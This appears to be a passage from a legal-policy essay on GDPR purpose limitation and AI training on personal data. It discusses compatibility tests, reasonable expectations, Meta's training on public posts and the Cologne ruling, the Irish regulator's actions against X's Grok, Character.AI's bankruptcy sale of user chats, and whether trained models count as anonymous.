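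Van Binsbergen and colleagues gave the judgement to a person from the start. Their system checks whether each request to use data is lawful, following rules written in a formal language. Using data for a different but compatible purpose is lawful if all of these hold:

- the action is necessary for the new purpose, which is sufficiently specific;
- an expert has declared the new purpose compatible with an earlier one;
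- the controller has a legal basis for the earlier purpose;
- whoever makes the request is the controller or a processor acting for it;
- everyone in the dataset has been told about the new purpose.

The system has no rule for working out compatibility, and it rejects the request if no expert has assessed it. If an expert finds purpose B compatible with A, and C compatible with B, the system does not infer that C is compatible with A. This guards against gradual drift from the original purpose. The system makes decisions easier to trace and audit, but if a careless expert approves the pricing plan, the software will still treat it as compatible.

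None of these projects produced a way to decide how much each factor should count. A program could record that both the school and the vehicle registry gave contact details to an outside organisation, but a person would still have to judge that the transfer was worth it for a dangerous car and not for a workshop.

### If the new purpose is incompatible

The Working Party said a controller could not make an incompatible use lawful by claiming a legitimate interest or rewriting its contract with customers. The ICO tells organisations that they must not reuse information they have already collected if the new purpose is incompatible, but its wording lets them collect new data for that purpose. The retailer could tell future customers about the sale plan from the start and train only on their chats, if it had a legal basis for doing so.

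The retailer could ask for consent to use the old chats. In one of the Working Party's examples, a tour operator photographs eight people on a mountain trek and shares the pictures privately with the group. Two years later, he wants to put some on his company's website. He asks each person at a reunion, has those who agree sign a short document, and uses only their pictures. The retailer would find this much harder with 400,000 chats. Many customers would have moved or changed their email address, and the retailer could not treat silence as agreement. It would end up with fewer chats, probably from the customers who trust it most.

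If the retailer anonymised the chats, it would not need to ask, but identifying details are hard to remove from chats. The Working Party warned that a motivated outsider can often identify at least some people in data the controller believes are anonymous. The retailer might do better to extract only what it needs, such as a count of the questions its assistant gets wrong, and write new training examples from that.

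Neither solution would work for the pricing plan, so the retailer would have to abandon it. Few customers would freely agree to be charged more for being ill or well off, and the retailer cannot use anonymous chats to decide whose bill to raise.

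## Finding out what people would reasonably expect

The compatibility test reflects the data subject's point of view mainly through her reasonable expectations. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, these expectations are part of the context in which the data was collected and are linked to her relationship with the controller. They also count in the balancing test for legitimate interests.

### Predictions and standards

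A reasonable expectation about data could be a prediction of what a company will do with it, or a standard for what people are entitled to from the company. In the same way, a commuter may expect her train to be late because it usually is, and still expect the railway to run it on time because she bought a ticket.

Reasonable expectation should not be judged only by what people predict will happen to their data, because distrust would then make reuse easier to justify. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 5,101 American adults in May 2023. Among those who had heard of AI, 80% thought companies would use it to put people's information to uses nobody originally intended, and 81% foresaw uses that would make people uncomfortable. These respondents were predicting reuse but hardly agreeing to it, and a company should not gain more freedom to reuse data because its customers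 distrust companies like it.

If reasonable expectation were only a standard, whoever applied it could ignore what people actually expected. A regulator could then call AI training unexpected or foreseeable depending on whether it liked the practice.

The best reading combines the two. It starts with what people in that situation knew and assumed. The word "reasonable" then excludes assumptions the law should not count, such as the belief that companies break their promises. It also adds what a sensible person would have realised if she had thought about it, such as that an employee will read her complaint.

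### Whether a company can create the expectation

Critics usually object that this standard is circular. A company could announce that it will train AI on its customers' messages, wait until they get used to the idea, and then cite their expectations as a reason to allow it.

American lawyers have argued for decades about how to determine what people reasonably expect, because courts use reasonable expectations of privacy to decide when the police need a warrant. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the Court thought judges would have to ask what protection people ought to have.

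According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), people are less likely to have expected AI training if the developer did not mention it, but mentioning it, even in a privacy policy, does not show that they expected it. Supervisory authorities should also consider people's relationship with the developer, the kind of service they were using, their privacy settings, whether the data were public, and whether people knew their data were online. The EDPB does not explain how much weight a very clear notice deserves.

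Another reply is that announcements change expectations less than the objection assumes. Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested this in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). They surveyed Americans before and after a surprising 2014 Supreme Court decision requiring the police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. Expectations of privacy rose slightly afterwards, but only among the 40% or so who had heard of the decision, and the effect had gone a year later. A privacy notice probably has even less effect than a ruling that made national news.

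Kirsten Martin's *Privacy Notices as Tabula Rasa* (2015) reports two experiments about online tracking in which participants read their own expectations into the privacy notice and thought it protected them more than it did.

These findings make it harder for a company to manufacture an expectation or to cite a notice as proof of one. They are less reassuring about practices that spread slowly through a whole industry, which people may come to expect without any announcement. Only the "standard" half of the concept can address such expectations.

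The objection is weakest when people see a clear notice and can easily refuse. A photographer who tells hotel guests that the next picture is for the brochure has created the expectation himself, but anyone who minds can step out of the frame.

### The date that counts

Expectations should be judged as they stood when the controller collected the data. Recital 47, which covers legitimate interests and which the EDPB applies to AI training, refers to what people could expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". Recital 50, which covers the compatibility test, gives no date, but it treats expectations as part of the context of collection, so it is most naturally read as using the same date.

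This also answers much of the circularity objection, because an announcement cannot change what people expected before they heard it. According to conference slides published by DSRI (2025), a German foundation for law and information technology, notices can create or undermine expectations, but only from the moment people receive them.

If people's expectations were judged at the date of reuse, a company could benefit simply by waiting, while its customers could not take back what they had written. Using that date does have some merit, because society's expectations change and it would be odd to forbid a use that everyone now welcomes. A controller can still mention a change in public attitudes, but as a separate argument and not as evidence of what people expected when they handed over the data.

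The vegetable-box retailer may need to reach different answers for a chat from 2021 and a chat from last month, because someone who wrote in 2021 had probably never used an AI chatbot.

### Meta's plan to train on public posts

After Meta announced plans to train its AI models on Facebook and Instagram posts, a German court had to decide what people expected and from when. Meta said on 10 June 2024 that training would start on 26 June. It postponed this after objections from regulators and consumer groups, then announced in April 2025 that training would start on 27 May. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25).

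Meta wanted to use content that adults had made public, including profile pictures, comments, reviews, photographs, videos and posts in public groups. It also wanted to use people's interactions with its AI features, but Verbraucherzentrale NRW's application covered only the public posts. The judgment is therefore of limited help to the retailer, whose customers wrote to it privately.

Meta told users about the plan through a press release, in-app notifications and emails. According to the translation of a later judgment published by PPC Land (2025), Meta disclosed that the plan covered all public information users had shared since creating their accounts. For someone who joined Facebook in 2008, that meant 17 years of posts.

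Users had about six weeks to fill in an objection form or make their posts private. The court found the form easy enough for an average user. It acknowledged that most people could hardly judge the technical questions behind the choice, but thought anyone in doubt could object.

The court also acknowledged gaps in the opt-out. Schools, kindergartens and companies could not object on behalf of their pages. A person who appeared in someone else's photograph might not have had an account, and depended on the account holder to object.

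Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor, is more critical of Meta's notices. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) describes the June 2024 emails as cryptic and the objection option as so well hidden that media outlets published instructions for finding it. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, later had Meta improve the objection form. Pesch still credits Meta for announcing its plan and letting people object, because users of X mostly learned from a viral post that their posts were being used to train its model, Grok.

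### What the Cologne court decided about expectations

The court divided the posts by date. It held that users could and should have expected AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, the day Meta had first planned to start. Although Meta had since withdrawn that plan, the court thought Meta's general intention was clear.

For older posts, the court found no such expectation. For a long time, many users had not known what AI was, or that developers train it on large amounts of data. Meta pointed out that other AI companies scraped the web for training data, but the court refused to let possibly abusive industry practices determine what people may expect. It noted that Meta's own terms contained protections against scraping. It also held that AI training went far beyond the general product improvements users might have expected.

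The court used both meanings of "expect". It considered what ordinary users knew about AI to work out what they would have predicted. But many people might by then have predicted the scraping too, so the court was applying a standard when it disregarded that.

The date of 26 June 2024 is the least convincing part of this reasoning. Someone who read that Meta had postponed its plan because of regulators' concerns could reasonably have concluded that her new posts were safe for now. The original notice was also vague. noyb argued in a June 2024 complaint that Meta had asked to use people's data for "artificial intelligence technology" without specifying a purpose. If an unclear announcement of a suspended plan is enough to create an expectation, the circularity objection is strong.

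The date of a post did not change the result. Meta's interest prevailed for newer posts because users should have expected them to be used for training. It also prevailed for older posts, even though users could not be expected to foresee this use, because they could object and the court considered Meta's interest very important. The court thought Meta probably needed European posts to adapt its AI to regional customs, and it gave weight to the EU's stated aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI.

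The Cologne court in effect let an opt-out offered in 2025 make up for the fact that people did not expect the processing in 2015. Recital 47 leaves room for this, because it provides only that people's interests "could" override the controller's when they do not expect further processing. But in a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, which the EDPB cites, the CJEU doubted that product improvement could outweigh users' interests, partly because users could not reasonably expect the processing. An opt-out can reduce the harm to people who notice it, but it does not help those who stopped using their accounts' email addresses years ago, or the friends who appear in users' photographs.

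### Legitimate interest, not compatibility

The Cologne court applied only the legitimate interests test, not the compatibility test in Article 6(4). Meta had not relied on Article 6(4), and the court held that the article does not by itself permit processing. The court listed purpose limitation among a developer's other duties but did not examine it closely because Verbraucherzentrale NRW had concentrated on other arguments.

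The judgment is therefore only provisional authority that Meta had a legal basis, and it does not establish that training a general-purpose model is compatible with running a social network. In a compatibility test, Meta would find it harder to justify using the older posts, since it could argue that training was already one of its stated purposes when it collected the newer ones. The court's finding that training went far beyond ordinary product improvement would count against Meta.

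Anyone citing the judgment should also know that the court ruled just eleven days after the application, on a summary review in which Meta only had to show that its facts were more likely true than not. The law firm Freshfields (2025) wrote that the court "convincingly dismissed" the application. Pesch, however, objects that the court gave too much weight to a one-page press release, which the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing and which cited no provision of the GDPR.

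Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the reasoning an important reference for any company that wants to train AI on its customers' data. That is a fair assessment with regard to the legal basis.

### The Hamburg commissioner and the later cases

The data protection commissioner of Hamburg, where Meta has an office, initially wanted to stop the training. Taylor Wessing reported that he had opened urgent proceedings and intended to ban training on German users' data for at least three months.

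He also spoke at the Cologne hearing. According to the judgment, he accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that training on the posts was in principle necessary, though he had doubts about details such as credit card numbers and number plates. He agreed that users had not expected their older posts to be used, but he would have treated them as expecting it only for posts made from about 27 May 2025, when training was due to begin. This would have added eleven months of posts to those whose use was unexpected.

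The commissioner also distinguished between training AI only to improve an existing service and training an independent model that anyone can use. People are more likely to expect the first. The retailer's repair plan is of the first kind and its sale plan is of the second, although a greengrocer's customers might not expect either plan.

Pesch, who spoke to two people at the hearing, reports that he expressed serious concerns about whether the training complied with the GDPR. Four days after the judgment he dropped his proceedings, citing the ruling and the need for a consistent European position. Meta began training the same day.

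Courts have mostly decided other challenges on timing. The Dutch foundation SOMI applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein for a similar injunction in June 2025. The court rejected the application on 12 August for lack of urgency, as Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie* records. Tar (2025), in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, reports that court documents nevertheless pointed to a likely breach of EU privacy law, which Meta denies. Because SOMI lost for acting too late, the decision does not support the one in Cologne.

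A single user had more success in Amsterdam, where he argued that an opt-out was not enough and that Meta needed his consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms*. On 19 June 2025 the court barred Meta from using his data until the main proceedings were decided. According to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)*, the court relied on urgency, because the use of his data would be irreversible, and did not rule on the substance. It also took his conduct as a sufficient sign that he did not consent, so it did not have to work out what a reasonable user would expect.

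SOMI has since brought a collective action in Germany seeking damages for users, as MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reported in February. A full trial could produce evidence that the urgent proceedings did not, such as evidence of what users understood. The Cologne court also left open the possibility of referring the question of sensitive data about third parties to the CJEU in any main proceedings.

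### California's factors

California has put reasonable expectations into binding regulations under its Consumer Privacy Act. A business may use personal information for purposes that the consumer would reasonably expect, or for other disclosed purposes that are compatible with the context of collection. Otherwise it needs her consent. The regulations base her expectations on five factors, most of them with examples:

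- **Relationship:** someone who uses a flashlight app does not expect it to collect her location.
- **Type and amount of information:** someone who gives a fingerprint to unlock her phone expects the company to use it only for that.
- **Source and method of collection:** someone who provides information while using one product may not expect the business to use it for another.
- **Disclosures:** it matters how specific, explicit, prominent and clear they were.
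- **Other companies:** an online shopper expects a courier to receive her address, but not a company whose role she cannot see.

A notice is only one of these factors, so a business cannot easily create an expectation by publishing a notice. The regulations do not mention surveys, and a business has to infer from the circumstances what people expect. This makes the Californian version closer to a standard than to a prediction of what people actually expect.

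The test for compatibility under the regulations is how the new purpose compares with what the consumer expected when the data was collected. In the regulations' examples, the link is strong when the new purpose is to repair errors in a service the consumer requested, and weak when a cloud storage company uses customers' information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The retailer's repair plan resembles the first example, although the errors are in the assistant and the customer may have asked only about her tomatoes. The sale plan is closer to the second.

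### What surveys have found

Surveys about AI training often measure what people want or what worries them, which isn't quite the same as what they would reasonably expect, the legally relevant question. In 2025, noyb paid the market research company GfK to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. noyb was campaigning against the training at the time, but the result is so lopsided that a more neutral sponsor would probably also have found little enthusiasm.

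The survey is weaker evidence about expectations. A user who remembered Meta's email could dislike the plan and still expect it. The survey also took place after Meta had announced the training, so it cannot show what users would have expected when they posted their holiday pictures in 2016.

In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of about 3,500 people in the United Kingdom, 83% of whom were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI. This concern suggests that people care who receives their data, and it is relevant to the consequences of a new use. But people can worry about something because they expect it, so their concern doesn't show that the sharing would be unexpected.

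An older study, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2016), came closer to the legal question. Ashwini Rao and colleagues asked 240 people what they thought 16 websites did with their data, compared the answers with the sites' privacy policies, and found mismatches about collection, sharing and deletion. The study did not cover AI training, but its method would suit a developer because it compares people's beliefs about a particular service with what that service does.

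### Measuring expectations before acting

A developer could run such a study before it trains anything. The retailer might start with a random sample of customers who had used the chat, including some who have since left. It would show them the chat window as it looked when they wrote, including the line beside it, and ask what they thought the shop would do with their messages. It has to ask this before mentioning AI, because people who have just read about AI training may say they had expected it.

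The retailer could then use a vignette experiment, in which researchers give each participant a short description of a possible use and vary its details at random. Some customers would read about an assistant for this shop and others about a model sold to strangers. In some versions, the retailer would remove names or let customers opt out. Comparing the groups would show which details change people's answers.

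Each customer should answer two separate questions, one about how likely she would have thought this use and one about how acceptable she finds it. Answers to the first question help with prediction, and answers to the second help with the standard. If many people find the repair plan acceptable but hardly anyone had thought of it, the retailer has a reason to tell customers about it and let them refuse, but it should not claim that they expected it.

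The retailer should also test different wordings of its question. "Fine-tune our support assistant" and "use your messages to teach a computer to answer other customers" may describe the same plan but get very different answers. If customers approve only when they read the developer's wording, their approval is poor evidence of what they would think once they understood the plan.

A sample that is large enough overall can include too few of the people with most to lose. With 400 randomly chosen customers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If one in twenty had mentioned an illness, the sample would include only about 20 of them, and the margin for that group would be about 22 points. The retailer would need to deliberately recruit more of these customers and should report their answers separately. It should also decide beforehand which results would make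 it change or abandon the plan, because a company that has already paid for the training has a strong motive to interpret the answers as support for the plan.

Even in a careful study, customers who have spent years using chatbots cannot reliably say what they would have thought in 2021, and showing them the old chat window helps only a little. The retailer may learn more from records made at the time, such as customers' questions about privacy or their complaints when it first used their data in a new way.

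People also cannot give useful answers about consequences they do not understand. Few customers know that a model may repeat parts of its training data, and explaining this in a survey changes the expectations the survey is meant to measure. The explanation is still worth giving before asking whether the use is acceptable, because an informed answer to that question is more useful than a spontaneous one.

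A survey also cannot determine how many people must expect a use for it to count as reasonably expected. Suppose 70% of customers expected the repair plan. The GDPR has no rule that a majority is enough, and the remaining 30% might include most of those who wrote about an illness. The retailer could use the result to support its assessment, but the customers who didn't expect the plan would still need an explanation and a chance to refuse before the training began.

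## Who makes the decision and who can overrule it

Under the GDPR, the retailer, as controller, is the first to judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, and it does not need anyone's permission to act on that judgment. Its customers, the supervisory authority and the courts usually get involved later, if they find out at all. But the retailer must be able to prove afterwards that the new use was compatible.

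### The written record

Article 30 requires most organisations to keep a register of their processing, with its purposes, the kinds of data and the recipients. An entry such as "support chats, used for AI training" goes some way towards this, but it doesn't explain why the retailer thought the training was allowed. To defend the repair plan, the retailer would need a record with:

- the wording customers saw beside the chat window, with its dates and the number of chats collected under each version;
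- the original purpose as the retailer reconstructed it, and the evidence for it;
- a description of the new use that a customer would recognise;
- its finding on each factor of the compatibility test, including those that count against the plan;
- the legal basis for the training;
- each safeguard, and who has to have it working by when;
- who took the decision, on what date, and who disagreed.

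The date matters because an authority will give little weight to reasoning the retailer wrote after the first complaint. When the facts change, for instance when another grocer asks to license the assistant, the record should go back to whoever made the decision.

If a new use is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires a fuller data protection impact assessment before it starts. If the risk would still be high after the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. This is the closest the GDPR comes to general advance review, but the controller itself estimates the remaining risk, so a controller that underestimates it can start without consulting the authority.

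### The data protection officer

Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer to advise them and monitor their compliance, and so must companies whose core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The organisation must involve the officer early and let her report to its top management. It may not tell her what to conclude or dismiss her for doing her job.

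The data protection officer cannot veto a plan. The CJEU held in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that an officer may not also hold a post in which she determines the purposes and means of processing, because she would be checking her own decisions. A managing director can therefore overrule her. Her influence comes largely from putting her objections in writing, since a director who knows that an authority may read them has a reason to answer them properly.

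### When a processor trains its own model

The software company that stores the retailer's chats may want to use them too. It probably holds chats from many other shops, and could train a support model on all of them and sell the model. Under Article 28(10), it would then count as a controller for that use, because it would no longer be acting on the retailer's instructions.

The software company would struggle to fulfil a controller's duties. It would have to compare its model with the retailer's purpose in collecting the chats, though it may never have seen the line beside the chat window. It would also need its own legal basis and have to inform customers who have never heard of it.

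The retailer may have agreed to this without noticing, through a clause about "improving our products" in the software company's standard terms. It then has to justify its own decision to let another company use its customers' messages for a new purpose. Under the CNIL's 2022 guidance on this situation, the original controller should test whether the particular reuse is compatible with the original purpose and give any permission in writing. A blanket permission in advance is not enough. A small shop may struggle to negotiate this with a large supplier, but it can look for a setting that turns the training off or choose another supplier.

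If the software company trained a model for the retailer alone, on the retailer's instructions, it would remain a processor. Shared tools are harder to classify. For example, a spam filter trained on every client's chats helps each client, although none of them asked for it. A supplier that would keep the model after a client leaves can hardly argue that it was working only on that client's behalf.

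### What the data subject can do

Consent gives the data subject the most control, because the controller must leave her data out if she does nothing. Consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. But withdrawing it does not make earlier processing unlawful, so someone who changes her mind after training has finished may gain little. Most developers avoid these problems by relying on legitimate interests instead.

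She also has a right under Article 13(3) to be told about a new purpose, even a compatible one, before a controller starts using data it collected from her for that purpose. The notice gives her no power to stop the plan, but without it she wouldn't know there was anything to object to. The GDPR sets no minimum period between the notice and the start of processing, so a company could send the email on Monday and begin training on Tuesday. A month's notice, as suggested for the repair plan, would be more useful.

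If the controller relies on legitimate interests, the person whose data it uses also has a qualified right to object under Article 21. Many companies instead offer an unconditional opt-out from AI training, which is easier for both sides as long as people see the notice and can find the form.

None of these rights helps people who don't know that a company has their data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, gives an example. If someone connects an AI agent to her email account, the agent can also read what her friends wrote to her, and they are unlikely to know the agent exists.

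### How a case reaches an authority, and what it can order

A data protection authority may learn about a new use from a complaint, a news report, a security breach or the company itself. Anyone can complain to the authority where they live. If the company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. For many large technology companies, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission, which received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than the year before (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

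Data protection authorities can warn a company before it starts processing data, order it to change or stop its processing, have data erased, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching purpose limitation. But they often choose a milder measure, such as a reprimand. William Fry's *A record breaking year* counts fifteen final decisions in the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s report on 2025. The DPC issued a reprimand wherever it found an infringement, except in the case of TikTok, which it fined €530 million over transfers of personal data.

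A company can challenge the authority's decision in court. A data subject can also sue the company for an order or for compensation without waiting for the authority. A court can replace the company's account of its purposes with the court's own finding, since the Court of Justice in Digi left it to the national court to determine those purposes.

### X, Grok and the Irish regulator

X, formerly Twitter, used its European users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's group of language models. The case shows that an authority can act quickly but may take a long time to decide whether the company broke the law.

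In August 2024 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court against X under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting processing when people's rights need urgent protection. Law Society Gazette's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024) reports that the DPC had never used this power before and did so only after extensive discussions with X. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it undertook to make the suspension permanent, and the court struck out the case.

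Three months is fast for a regulator, but X processed a great many posts in that time. No judge ruled on whether the training had been lawful, and an undertaking to stop using the posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The DPC asked the EDPB for general guidance, which led to the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models.

In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened an inquiry into whether X's Irish company had lawfully processed the public posts of EU and EEA users to train Grok. The announcement mentions lawfulness and transparency among "a range of key provisions" under examination but does not name purpose limitation, so the DPC could finish the inquiry without deciding whether training Grok was compatible with the original purpose of running a social network.

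The DPC appears to have reached no decision by early December 2026, almost twenty months later. Someone whose posts X used in May 2024 still doesn't know whether that was legal. In February 2026, the DPC opened a second inquiry into X over sexualised images of people made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In November, it asked X to stop training on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relies on reporting by POLITICO.

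The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has had quicker results by intervening before a product launches. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from its inquiries, in which companies discuss planned AI products with its staff while they can still change the design. According to the statement of 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents and similar tools could access. The DPC told them that such training would not comply with the GDPR and obtained commitments from them not to do it.

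The retailer's chats are different because customers sent them to the company that wants to use them. But the DPC would probably be interested if a shop's agent started reading customers' private email.

Outsiders can't easily check this kind of supervision. The DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so users have to trust the DPC to enforce them. This supervision can also leave it unclear whether an AI use is lawful. In its discussions with Meta and LinkedIn about AI training, the DPC required better information for users, less use of data and protections for under-18s. But according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, it has neither approved the training nor found it compliant. Companies may be more willing to cooperate because the DPC took X to court.

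### Character.AI's chats and their next owner

Personal data can also pass to a new owner who plans to use it differently. Character.AI, an American service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Some of the characters posed as therapists or doctors, and users had told them about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

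Much of the argument was about what users had been promised. If a company's privacy policy prohibits passing on personal information, American bankruptcy law allows the company to sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves the sale after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued its policy already permitted the transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". The company's reading of its own policy therefore affected whether anyone independent would examine the sale.

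Chatbot statements were also evidence of what users had understood. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a chatbot assuring a user that it would not share their conversation "without your explicit permission". Such assurances would count under the Article 29 Working Party's method of reconstructing a purpose, because they came from the company's own product and users had little reason to doubt them.

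The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but later ordered an appointment. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, chose the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson. She advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy, and the court decides.

Users had little time to react. Character.AI filed the contract it had signed with the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, on 16 November. Under the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), most objections to the sale were due two days later. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order transferring the chats without further consent from anyone. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and users' consent expired when the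 sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules afterwards.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to sell user chats. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), they complained that the plan did not bind the buyer to the existing privacy policy, did not let users delete their data before the transfer, and did not limit what the buyer could do with the data, including reselling it. TechSpot points out that long, emotionally candid conversations are valuable for training chatbots to sound human.

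Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, up from its original $10 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

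The company has a point about continuity, because a user who opens her old chats on the same service in January is using them for much the same purpose as before, and deleting everything would harm people who value them. Leaving out children's data also addresses one of the states' most serious concerns, at least for users whose age the company knows. But the announcement sets no limits on training or resale for adults' chats. It includes the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy standards", which is hard to enforce unless the court writes it into the order.

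Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company obtained its data and built its models. A long pause could reduce what creditors recover and leave users without the service, because a bankrupt company may not be able to keep the platform running. Enforceable conditions on later uses would address most of this concern with less harm to creditors and users.

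Under the GDPR, data already collected would keep its original purpose after a change of owner. If another grocer bought the vegetable-box retailer and went on delivering to its customers, it could keep using the chats to deal with their problems. If it wanted to use the chats to train a model for sale, it would face the same compatibility test as the old owner.

### Whether the developer should judge first

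The best argument for letting the developer judge first is that it knows the most. It can look at the chats, test whether the model repeats them and try a version without the health details. An outsider would have to learn all this from documents the developer wrote. Letting the developer judge first is also quicker, and most new uses are minor. If the DPC had to approve every new way a shop wanted to analyse customer complaints, it would have less time for cases like X's.

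On the other hand, the developer benefits if the new use is found to fall within the original purpose. It also chooses how to describe the use, which can determine the answer, and the people a mistake would harm take no part in the decision. The evidence on how carefully organisations make these judgements is discouraging. MLex's *Failure to meet GDPR basics in Ireland is widespread, DPC report says* (2026) lists the governance of AI tools among the regulator's recurring concerns. Regulators mostly see organisations that have gone wrong, so we can't infer from this how common bad judgement is, but it suggests that a duty to keep records is not enough by itself.

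The best guide to who should decide seems to be how easily a mistake can be undone. If the retailer sorts complaints in a new way and customers object, it can stop, and little harm remains. Training is harder to reverse, especially once other companies have the model. So it makes sense to let the developer make the first judgement on small, reversible uses, and to require an outside opinion before training on intimate data or on the data of people who cannot realistically refuse. The retailer could run its repair plan without an outside opinion if it removed the sensitive messages first, but Character.AI's buyer should need one before training on the therapy chats.

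### Committees, trusts and other outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can include ethics committees as well as regulators. Universities have long sent research on people to these committees, which can refuse approval. Committees that companies and public bodies set up for data projects usually only advise.

Advice can still be useful if the public can read it. West Midlands Police in England has an ethics committee that reviews the force's data projects and publishes its papers. In 2020 those papers showed that a system for predicting serious violence had a coding flaw that made it unusable. To bring this to light, the committee needed access to the facts and permission to publish them, but not a veto.

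A committee that depends on the company it reviews can also disappear when the company reorganises. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health work in 2016. The panel published two annual reports, which included criticisms. It ended after DeepMind announced in 2018 that its health team would move to Google. Patients might have wanted somebody to ask at that point what the move meant for their records.

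A data trust goes further by giving control of the data to trustees who must act in the interests of the people concerned. In principle, this removes the conflict of interest, and trustees could negotiate with a developer on behalf of thousands of people who would never read a notice. There is much less evidence that it works in practice. The best-known proposal came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which suggested in 2018 that an independent trust control data collected in a new Toronto neighbourhood. Critics asked why a company that wanted the data should design the body that would supervise it. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020, and the trust never made a decision.

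Europe's health data permits will test a stronger model, in which a public body decides before anyone gets access. That would be excessive for a greengrocer, which could instead ask a small panel of customers, including some who had mentioned an illness in their chats, to review the repair plan with an outside privacy adviser. The retailer should publish their advice before training starts and explain any disagreement with it. The panel could not stop the plan, but customers would learn of any disagreement while they could still opt out.

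## Reusing a trained model for a purpose its data were not given for

The compatibility test applies only to personal data. A trained model is a large set of numbers, and if nobody can recover information about identifiable people from it, it is not personal data. Its owner can then sell it or use it for an unrelated task without comparing the new purpose with the old one.

### Where purpose limitation stops

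In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and law professor Hannah Ruschemeier give an example of a model being reused for a new purpose. A social media platform trains a model on data from 1,000 users to recognise alcohol abuse from the posts people like and the websites they visit, so that it can show information about prevention programmes to those who may need it. Later, an employer uses the model to screen job applicants.

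The GDPR covers the training, because the platform processes its users' data, and the screening, because the employer processes an applicant's data. The applicant was not among the 1,000 users, so any compatibility test at the screening stage compares the screening with the purpose for which her own data were collected, not with what the platform told its users. Between training and screening, the platform stores, copies and sells the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not cover this stage.

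The gap is narrower if the platform planned the sale from the start, because the plan is then part of the purpose of training. The test cannot cover a use that somebody first thinks of a year later. Likewise, the vegetable-box retailer needs a new assessment to license its repaired assistant to other grocers if the assistant still contains customers' personal data. The GDPR does not require one if the assistant is anonymous and the retailer thought of licensing it only after the training.

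In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that Article 6(4) may be relevant to AI models and that supervisory authorities should assess whether it applies, but it did not analyse compatibility.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier found this unconvincing. That December the EDPB accepted that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but said that authorities must check each case, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters.

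A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely to reveal the personal data of anyone in its training data. The likelihood must be insignificant both that someone could extract the data directly from the model and that someone could obtain them by querying it, even by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. The retailer's assistant therefore counts as personal data if one customer's data are recoverable, even if nothing can be recovered from the other chats.

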